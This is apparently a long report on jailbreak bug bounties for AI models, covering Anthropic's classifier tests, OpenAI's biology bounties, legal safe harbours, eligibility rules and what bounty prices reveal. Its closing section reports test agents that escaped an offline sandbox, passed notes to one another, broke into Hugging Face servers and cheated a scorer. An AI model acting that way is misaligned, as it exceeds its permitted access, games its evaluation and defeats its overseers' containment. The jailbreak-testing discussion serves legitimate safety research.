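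The system was an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, and the test focused on the four kinds of weapon. Sharma and colleagues report that 800 people applied and that Anthropic invited 405, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The testers received ten questions, and a grading model compared each answer they obtained with a list of key facts that usually appear when a model without safeguards answers the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, so a tester could earn money without finding a universal jailbreak.

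None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester's reports together passed on six. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

Anthropic excluded one report of an apparent universal jailbreak after tracing it to a fault in the software around the classifier, which let through some text that the classifier had flagged. The exclusion was fair in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could still have exploited the fault.

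The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the result was weak evidence of how well a product that Anthropic could sell would perform.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then built a version that cost 23.7% more to run than an unguarded model and refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

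From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours trying.

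Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four teams did so in the last two:

- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass every level.
- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova were the first to pass every level with a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions.
- Andres Aldana also passed every level, but not with a universal jailbreak.

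Tagliabue and Aldana each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised only two prizes but rewarded all four teams, for a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the procedure to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

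### Anthropic's continuing programme

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a short invitation-only programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme tested unreleased classifiers that were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard of protection that Anthropic's scaling policy sets for more capable models. The programme ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

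By March 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that revealed detailed information about biological threats. Researchers can apply at any time. Accepted researchers get the list of questions and free access to a test copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic alone decides the reward, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

Suppose Brackwater's engineer thinks she could extend her one-question jailbreak to a whole field. She has to apply before she sees the questions, so she can't know in advance whether her method would qualify. She also has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. She may tell people that the programme exists and that she takes part, but she needs Anthropic's permission to describe the questions, the classifiers or any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic can use and publish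 what she submits indefinitely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from bounties on four successive designs, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it passes at the half-detail standard on at least six of eight questions. The last column counts jailbreaks that passed on all eight.

| Design | Model it protected | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Passed on all eight |
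|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, followed by a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

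The four complete successes against the oldest design took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' estimates. The one against the next design took 100 hours. The testers' reports helped Anthropic decide what to rebuild, since testers had exploited the fact that the old classifiers judged questions and answers separately.

The newest design also needs much less extra computation, roughly 1% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a one-month trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of queries, so its good result didn't depend on refusing nearly half of what people asked.

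During the program, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut them for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. It also gave testers old questions and grading sheets for practice, which improved their reports.

In June 2026, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cybersecurity, inviting researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. It also proposed grading each jailbreak by how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic presented the scheme as a starting point for discussion with other companies, researchers and governments.

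### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's first paid search of this kind covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to answer all the questions with several prompts. The table shows how the main reward changed.

| Announced | System | Task for the full reward | Full reward |
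|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answer ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Answer five biological questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, with later changes announced to participants | Defeat a preset biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

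In the three earlier programmes, the prompt had to work in a chat with no earlier messages. The moderation condition first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). It makes some sense, because OpenAI can investigate a user whose requests trigger an alarm. But if the alarm comes after the answers have reached the user, the user already has the information. A report of that failure would still be valuable, but OpenAI could pay for it only through its smaller, discretionary rewards.

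OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and limited testing to one app. A jailbreak has to work on fewer questions to win, although five hard questions may be a tougher test than ten easy ones. The questions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the test became easier or harder.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a permanent private programme. It doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.6. The doubled reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on July 27.

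OpenAI's entry conditions have changed little. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and need a ChatGPT account. In 2025 they also had to write a 150-word plan. OpenAI invites some researchers from a vetted list and selects others from the applications. Everyone it accepts signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms published for the first three programmes, the agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

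### What a search that finds nothing shows

A failed search is evidence about one system, attacked by a particular group for a certain prize and number of hours. Anthropic's invited test and its public challenge differed in all four. The invited testers, who were offered rewards for partial success, found no universal jailbreak against classifiers that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Participants in the public challenge attacked a different setup, and one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

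The two results may look contradictory, but a rough calculation shows that they needn't be, even if both systems were equally strong. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak once in every *H* hours on average, and every hour of work is equally likely to succeed. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is

e^(−*T*/*H*)

Sharma and colleagues' central estimate for the invited test was 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If that were the true rate for both systems, the invited test would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing:

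e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28

With a universal jailbreak every 1,000 hours, the chance would have been below 1%. So the invited test was good evidence that the prototype wasn't that weak, but poor evidence that it was stronger than the system in the public challenge. Not all hours are equally productive, though, because an expert may achieve more in the tenth hour than a beginner does in the hundredth.

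Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing the newest classifiers. At the public challenge's success rate, there would be a 63% chance of finding none in that time. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the newest classifiers are stronger than the ones people broke in February 2025.

The count of high-risk jailbreaks is more informative. At the oldest design's rate of 13 in 695,000 queries, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but they found one. At that rate, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new design is probably better, but we would learn a lot from one more campaign of the same size.

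The results of a search also depend on who does the searching. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If they had reported only the bounty results, a reader could easily have concluded that no such jailbreak existed.

The choice of questions also affects the result. In the invited test, four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest. A developer could make its model look safer by adding one very hard question, or make universal jailbreaks look common by choosing ten easy ones. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that someone trying to cause harm would need answered.

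In June 2026, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. It also relied on monitoring to catch attacks that got past the classifiers.

### Entry, secrecy, scope and pay

Restricting entry keeps out people who might find jailbreaks. Anthropic turned away 395 applicants for the invited test, and 222 of those it accepted never met its definition of an active tester. The public challenge showed that a developer can run a test open to anyone, but it is still unclear whether testers find more jailbreaks when entry is open.

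Anthropic says it uses invitations to keep the number of reports small enough to respond quickly. Security is another reason, because feedback on which answers are accurate would be very useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon, and an open bounty would give them an innocent explanation for asking. This justifies checking who tests the newest models. The argument is less convincing for a temporary challenge on an older model with carefully chosen questions, which Anthropic has already run once.

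Secrecy is easier to justify for methods than for figures about the search. Publishing a working universal jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed it, and perhaps afterwards if other companies' models had the same weakness. But knowing the number of testers, hours, successes and payments would hardly help them. Anthropic published these figures for its 2024 test and many of them for later ones. When OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. It may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted a harder search, or because it had learned how valuable such reports were.

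Published summaries can also leave out important results. Anthropic's overview of the newer classifiers mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues' paper lists four universal jailbreaks of their later implementation of the first-generation design, and mentions the outside experts' success in a footnote.

The agreements may slow fixes at other companies too. If a tester in Anthropic's programme finds that her jailbreak also works on an OpenAI model, she needs Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI. The two companies could solve this by agreeing to share such reports.

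The programmes cover few of the harms that jailbreaks can cause. A universal jailbreak bounty in biology, for example, doesn't pay for jailbreaks that get a chatbot to help someone harass a former partner. Starting with biology is still reasonable, because a single success could contribute to many deaths and a list of questions can capture much of what an attacker needs. Cybersecurity is harder to fit into such a list, since a defender and an attacker may need the same answer. A scale that measures what the jailbreak adds to existing tools suits that field better than a fixed number of passes.

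Most testers are poorly paid. The invited test paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, excluding almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid for survey responses. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour on average, and everyone outside the four winning teams got nothing. A tester who found a universal jailbreak in 27 hours and received $25,000 would earn more than $900 an hour, but testers can't count on that when they start.

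Higher rewards would probably attract better searches. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive, since they could collect the reward once an answer was half as detailed as one from an unguarded model. Anthropic has since more than doubled its maximum reward. OpenAI has doubled its own to $50,000, still well below the $172,000 that Pogorelec reports for an exceptional security flaw with every bonus. OpenAI may expect security flaws to affect more customers, or it may have to compete harder for people who find them. But if a universal biology jailbreak is as dangerous as the company's private programme implies, there is a good case for paying at least as much for it.

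## Who may test, and with what legal protection

Brackwater's engineer broke Anthropic's usage policy by making forty jailbreak attempts without prior authorisation. The policy allows security research on another company's systems within the rules of that company's bug bounty. But this exception is in the section on hacking, so it doesn't clearly cover attempts to get past Claude's own refusals.

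It is unclear whether Anthropic authorises testing when it asks people to report jailbreaks in detail. A researcher could argue that it does, but the request appears in bounty rules that put jailbreaks out of scope, and people could have a jailbreak to report without testing, because they found it by accident or saw it online. Until Anthropic clarifies this, a cautious researcher would report the first success and stop, though the report would be much weaker.

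### Suspended accounts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved. In the one case it describes, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

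A suspension can do a researcher more harm than the loss of the fee, because she often needs the same account for her other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder topics to avoid trouble, or shared serious findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but their sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred from starting.

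### The two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise both a legal and a technical safe harbour for research into any behaviour that the usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers and treats their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It also gives up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. In return, the researcher stays within the testing scope, avoids other people's data, reports flaws promptly and keeps them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer can't be the only judge of whether the researcher acted in good faith.

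Testers have some reason to fear legal trouble. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

The technical safe harbour protects a researcher's account. In one version, a university or another trusted body decides who gets research access and takes responsibility for any misuse. In another, the researcher registers her project in advance. If the developer's monitoring then flags her account, staff compare her requests with the registered plan. She can appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets an answer within about 30 days.

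This second version would do little to help Brackwater's engineer, because one of the suggested tests is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. Her jailbreak is as real as one found by a professor, but she would need a university to vouch for her.

Developers can also object that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what someone did, which the developer can examine afterwards, so a criminal gains nothing by making the claim. This reasoning works well for someone who tests whether a model ranks rental applicants by race, but poorly for nerve agents, because an impostor would have the recipe before anyone examined the account. In fields that dangerous, it makes more sense to check people before they start. The paper says these trade-offs need more empirical study.

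### HackerOne's terms for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt, on a limited basis, "such Good Faith AI Research from any relevant restriction" in its terms of service or usage policy. It also promises to "not bring legal action against you or report you" for the research, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections.

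Testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" counts as good faith if the researcher tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Someone who withholds a finding until the company pays, or who copies the model to build a competitor, may lose the protection. If Anthropic adopted these terms and included Claude in their scope, the engineer's forty attempts would probably be exempt.

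HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that a company shouldn't decide by itself what counts as good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the tester disagree, they are supposed to look to best practice. But HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so the company could still impose its own view.

Even a company that keeps every promise leaves some risks open:

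- **Scope.** Adopting the terms doesn't add anything to a programme's scope. A company could display HackerOne's safe harbour badge and leave its newest model off the list.
- **Other companies.** HackerOne's text warns that "third parties are not bound by this safe harbor statement". If the engineer tests a planted email through a letting agent's mailbox, the mail provider can still object. The adopting company will confirm her good faith if someone else sues her and she asks for help.
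- **Criminal law.** A company can promise not to report her, but it can't bind a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues note that in some places it is a crime to knowingly get a model to generate certain content, even for a test.
- **Her account.** The exemption should remove the contractual reason for a ban. But the text doesn't explicitly promise to keep her account open or restore it after an automated suspension, as a technical safe harbour would.

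GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, is more careful about sharing researchers' reports with other companies. Before it shares even anonymous details of a report with an affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. An AI developer could easily adopt these rules.

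The criminal risk is smaller in the United States than the law alone suggests. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant its AI terms to build on that change. However, the department's definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice. The policy also doesn't bind prosecutors in Britain, where Brackwater's engineer lives.

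### What developers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in January 2024 after reading a draft of the safe harbour paper. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to the legal safe harbour they proposed, although the protection's exact scope was unclear. The word "academic", for example, might exclude someone who works for a software firm. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had no safe harbour but allowed deliberate attacks on its API if testers immediately reported any forbidden output. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each kept the sole right to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

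A year later, little had changed. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the brief, points out that many companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They had kept that promise mainly for security flaws, for which they already paid bounties.

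Longpre and others returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne's own terms follow recommendations to extend safe harbours to AI research, and it lists the paper among them. Any company can therefore now use the proposal as a standard text, but leading developers that do so are harder to find.

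In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow them. The promise doesn't cover jailbreaks, and it doesn't mention accounts. HackerOne's record of these rules shows neither its AI safe harbour nor its older one for security research, the Gold Standard. The record of Anthropic's previous disclosure policy did show the Gold Standard, even though that policy also let Anthropic alone judge good faith, which contradicts HackerOne's guidance. The blank field in the newer record could be an oversight, and Anthropic may have filled it since.

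OpenAI runs its bounties through Bugcrowd, so it wouldn't have a HackerOne badge, though it could make the same promises in its own words. When OpenAI announced its safety bounty in March 2026, it didn't mention a safe harbour or say whether the 2024 wording protects people who report the new kinds of flaw.

### Who may take part

Anthropic's public bounty excludes anyone on a sanctions list and anyone who lives in a country "sanctioned by the United States Government". This clearly excludes a researcher in Tehran, but it is less clear whether it excludes one in Shanghai, because the United States has sanctioned particular Chinese companies and officials without embargoing the whole country. The table compares this rule with Anthropic's rules for customers and for testers in its private jailbreak programme.

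| Person | As a customer | In the public security bounty | In the jailbreak programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Iran | Refused | Refused | Can't open the account she needs |
| Lives in China | Refused | Unclear, and she can't open an account to test with | Can't open the account she needs |
| Lives in Singapore, works for a Chinese-owned firm | Her firm is refused | No published rule excludes her | Anthropic decides on her application |

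Under the bounty rule, eligibility depends only on the researcher, while under the customer rule it also depends on who owns her employer. The difference is reasonable for the public bounty, because a researcher who reports a faulty billing page gains no new access to Claude, so it hardly matters who employs her. Testers in the jailbreak programme do gain access, so the reasons for checking customers apply to them too.

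Both companies choose who joins their private searches for jailbreaks. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Some applicants without such contacts never got an answer. This impression is weak evidence of favouritism, but a company can't easily disprove favouritism if it doesn't explain its refusals.

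Confidentiality requirements also exclude some researchers. In its public bounty, Anthropic supports researchers who want to publish, asks only to agree on the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its jailbreak programme, however, requires a non-disclosure agreement, so a doctoral student who has to publish her results would be taking a serious risk by joining. Yet the programme is also the clearest way to get prior authorisation, so researchers who want to test Claude's refusals without breaking the usage policy usually have to accept the secrecy.

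### Machine-written reports and GitHub's split

The large number of machine-written reports has given companies another reason to be selective. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would split its bounty into a public and a private programme to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports". Anyone can still use the public programme, but the best rewards go to members of the private one. The table shows the rewards for reports made from July 27 and how many findings at one level a researcher needs to qualify for the private programme.

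| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub's public bug bounty programme previously paid from $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), and GitHub cut the rewards at all other severity levels by at least half.

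Newcomers earn less than members for the flaws that qualify them for GitHub's private programme. A researcher who qualifies with two high-severity flaws earns $10,000, while a member would have earned $40,000 for the same work. One who qualifies with a single critical flaw earns at least $20,000 less than a member would. OpenAI's loyalty bonus also favours established researchers, but it adds only 15%, while GitHub pays members three to four times as much as non-members.

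GitHub also limits newcomers to four submissions until they reach a minimum HackerOne score for report quality. That is too few to collect seven low-severity findings, and enough to collect four medium-severity ones only if every report succeeds. A careful beginner can reach the score and lift the limit, but someone who misjudges her first few reports may not get another chance.

GitHub tightened its rules earlier in the year but welcomed AI-assisted research if a person had validated the finding, according to daily.dev's summary of the change. It also began to give merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings.

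The split is much better for newcomers than closing the bounty, as curl did. A track record is also quick to check, while an engineer may need hours to discover that a long report is nonsense. But a track record is only a rough guide to the value of a report about AI. Planting an instruction in an email takes no programming, and Longpre and colleagues cite a study in which researchers jailbroke GPT-4 using languages rare in training data. A translator who has never used HackerOne could easily make the next such finding.

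GitHub could remove most of the penalty by paying newcomers the difference once they qualify. Spammers would gain nothing because they would never qualify. GitHub already allows itself to pay discretionary bonuses.

### A researcher in Shanghai

Suppose a biologist in Shanghai finds a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer most of her questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. She reached Claude through a VPN and an account that a friend opened in Singapore.

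She has already broken the usage policy twice, by using Claude from an unsupported region and by jailbreaking it without authorisation. Her friend has also broken the policy, which forbids giving other people access in breach of the regional rules. If she emails Anthropic enough detail to replicate the jailbreak, that may also be enough for the company to find the account.

She probably has no safe harbour, because Anthropic's promise doesn't cover jailbreaks and she may also fail the residence condition. HackerOne's AI terms would help more, but it is debatable whether a location rule is a "relevant restriction". No company can exempt her from Chinese or American law.

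She can't expect payment either. Anthropic pays for universal biology jailbreaks only through its private programme, which she can't join because she can't open the required account. OpenAI and Google wouldn't pay for a jailbreak through their public bounties.

Her remaining choices are to send the report anyway, find an eligible colleague to submit it, publish it or do nothing. Publishing would give attackers the method before Anthropic could respond. Doing nothing is safest for her and her friend, but it leaves the flaw open to the next person who finds it.

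Anthropic has good reasons to refuse her access to Claude, and sanctions law could prevent it from paying some researchers abroad. Neither is a reason to discourage her report, because reading an email gives her no new access to the model. Anthropic could promise not to sue people in any country over what they reveal in a report, provided they made only as many requests as they needed and kept the answers private, and it could still close their accounts.

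Nobody needs 28.8 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, to demonstrate a jailbreak, so a company caught distilling Claude on that scale could not plausibly claim to have been testing it. It is harder to deal with someone who extracts dangerous answers for his own use and then reports the jailbreak to hide his purpose. The promise should therefore cover only lawsuits over the testing itself, and leave Anthropic free to investigate the sender and alert the authorities if it finds signs of a weapons project. The biologist would still face some risk, which an independent organisation could reduce by passing on her report without her name.

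## What these choices show about a company's priorities

Anthropic says it gives up sales to keep Claude away from hostile governments, and OpenAI says it pays bug bounties because it wants to prevent harm. Both statements may be true, but a company that cared only about profit could make them too. A rule is evidence of other priorities only if such a company would probably not have adopted it.

### Costly signals

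A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for a company without the stated priority. Suppose Brackwater tells tenants that it values quick replies. Any firm could say that. But if Brackwater also pays £50 to every tenant who waits more than a day, a slow firm would lose money by copying it, so the offer is some evidence that Brackwater does value quick replies.

Let *c* be the cost of an act, *s* the side benefits that any company would get from it, such as good publicity, and *v* its extra value to a company that really has the priority. A company without the priority acts only if *s* is at least as large as *c*. A company with it acts if *s* + *v* is at least as large as *c*. The act therefore separates the two companies only when

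*s* < *c* ≤ *s* + *v*

A ban on using a model to make nerve gas is weak evidence of a company's priorities, because it costs the company almost no sales and may spare it a scandal. The ban may be sincere, but a cynical company would adopt it too.

The inference from a rule to a priority has three premises:

1. The company chose the rule freely.
2. The rule cost the company something.
3. The stated priority explains the rule better than the company's other motives do.

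### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic chose its ownership rule fairly freely. No law made it refuse every Chinese-owned company abroad, and OpenAI and Google were still selling to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups in July 2026. Anthropic already refused companies based in China before the rule, and OpenAI's products were unavailable there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

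An Anthropic executive put the rule's cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In its funding announcement that week, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion in August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. A cost of $200 million a year would be about 4% of that revenue. Annualised revenue had been growing by an average of $500 million a month, and at that rate Anthropic could replace the loss in about twelve days.

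That is a real cost, but the company could easily bear it. It is also a forecast by an executive whose company benefits from looking principled, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

Protection from distillation is the strongest rival explanation, and Anthropic gave it as one of its own reasons. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion. If they valued all its revenue at the same rate, permanently losing 4% of it would reduce that value by about $7 billion. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented copying that would have reduced Anthropic's value by as much. That is possible for a company whose value depends on having better models than its rivals. But Anthropic's later claim about 25,000 fake Alibaba accounts suggests that the rule works only partly.

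Anthropic may also have wanted favour in Washington. In its announcement, it called for strong export controls and said that responsible AI companies should serve American and allied strategic interests. Any such effort failed, since the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk six months later, but pleasing the government could still have been a motive. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because the company kept two limits on military use even though it lost the government's favour by doing so.

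The executive's figure was for sales that Anthropic expected to lose because of the new rule, so the closed Chinese market matters less than it seems to. It meant that the company had little future growth in China to give up.

How far should this move a reader? Suppose she starts at even odds that Anthropic seriously cares about keeping Claude from hostile states. She thinks a company that cares would adopt such a rule 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would adopt it 30% of the time for commercial or political reasons. She should then raise her estimate to

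0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 67%

These numbers are invented, but the real figure in place of the 30% is well above zero, so the rule can't settle the question. The rule is also evidence about only one priority, since a company could care a great deal about the Chinese army and very little about a tenant who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot.

### What bounty prices measure

A company's list of rewards doesn't necessarily show what it fears most. The table compares the highest published rewards for four kinds of report.

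| Report | Developer | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak in biology | OpenAI | $50,000 |
| Universal jailbreak in biology | Anthropic | $35,000 |
| Critical security flaw in a core product | OpenAI | $30,000 base, or $100,000 if exceptional |
| Safety flaw, such as a hijacked agent | OpenAI | $7,500 |
| Theft of a model's confidential parameters | Google | About $5,000 |

The size of a bounty clearly depends on something besides the damage a flaw could do. Google plainly thinks the parameters of its best model are worth more than the $5,000 bounty, and someone who reached them through a badly protected server could probably claim a larger reward from its ordinary security program. In 2024 OpenAI offered to reward academic research on the disclosure of model weights only "in some very limited cases", though the weights were among its most valuable property.

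A simple model helps to explain them. Let *L* be the loss that a company avoids by fixing a flaw, counting harm to other people as heavily as the company cares about it. Let *r* be the chance that a good report leads to a fix, and *C* the cost of reading all the reports it takes to find one good one. The most the company should be willing to pay is

*rL* − *C*

Suppose a server flaw and an agent's bad behaviour would each cause a loss of $100,000, and that reviewing a report costs $500. If engineers can fix 90% of server flaws and half the reports are good, the company should pay up to $89,000 for a good report. For the agent, suppose a good report leads to a fix only 20% of the time, and reviewers must read 50 reports to find a good one. A good report then prevents an average loss of $20,000 but costs $25,000 to find, so the company should offer nothing for it, even though it cares equally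 about both flaws.

Reports of universal jailbreaks in biology are relatively easy to check and act on, because reviewers can quickly grade the answers to a fixed list of questions and engineers can retrain a classifier in response. A report that an agent once did something alarming may take days to investigate and lead to no fix.

The supply of people who find flaws also affects the price. Someone who finds a way into ChatGPT accounts can sell it to criminals, so OpenAI has to compete with them. Almost nobody wants to buy a report of an agent that misbehaved on its own. *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026) links OpenAI's November increase to growing worries about AI attacks, which would make an unreported security flaw more damaging even if OpenAI's priorities had not changed. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers also use its models to find and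 reproduce flaws, in what the company calls the Defense Factory. As those models improve, OpenAI may need outsiders less for ordinary bugs and more for the ones its models miss.

Some flaws also have legal consequences for the company. If a flaw exposes customers' personal data, European law often requires the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours, and a fine may follow. Strange behaviour by a model often creates no such duty.

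A change in the reward for one task is better evidence of a company's priorities than a comparison between tasks, because the difficulty of checking stays about the same. Anthropic more than doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak between August 2024 and March 2026, and OpenAI doubled its own in July 2026. These increases suggest both companies wanted the reports more. They may also reflect that the work became harder, since the only complete success against Anthropic's second design took almost four times as long as the average one against the first.

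A high maximum reward costs a company nothing until somebody earns it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the spring or early summer of 2026, counts only six rewarded reports in the safety bounty since July 2025, months before OpenAI announced that programme publicly. The safety bounty's average reward over the latest three months was $250, the minimum.

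If all six had earned the maximum of $7,500, OpenAI would have paid $45,000, which is too little to count as a costly signal for a company of its size. Reviewers' salaries add to the cost, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

### A model that goes too far without an attacker

Companies design most bug bounties for cases in which someone attacks a system and harms someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, although nobody had told them to.

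OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a given software flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Some tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

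OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and they used the store to leave one another notes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

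The agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the software store. They then used passwords and keys they found in public, and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right flag by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

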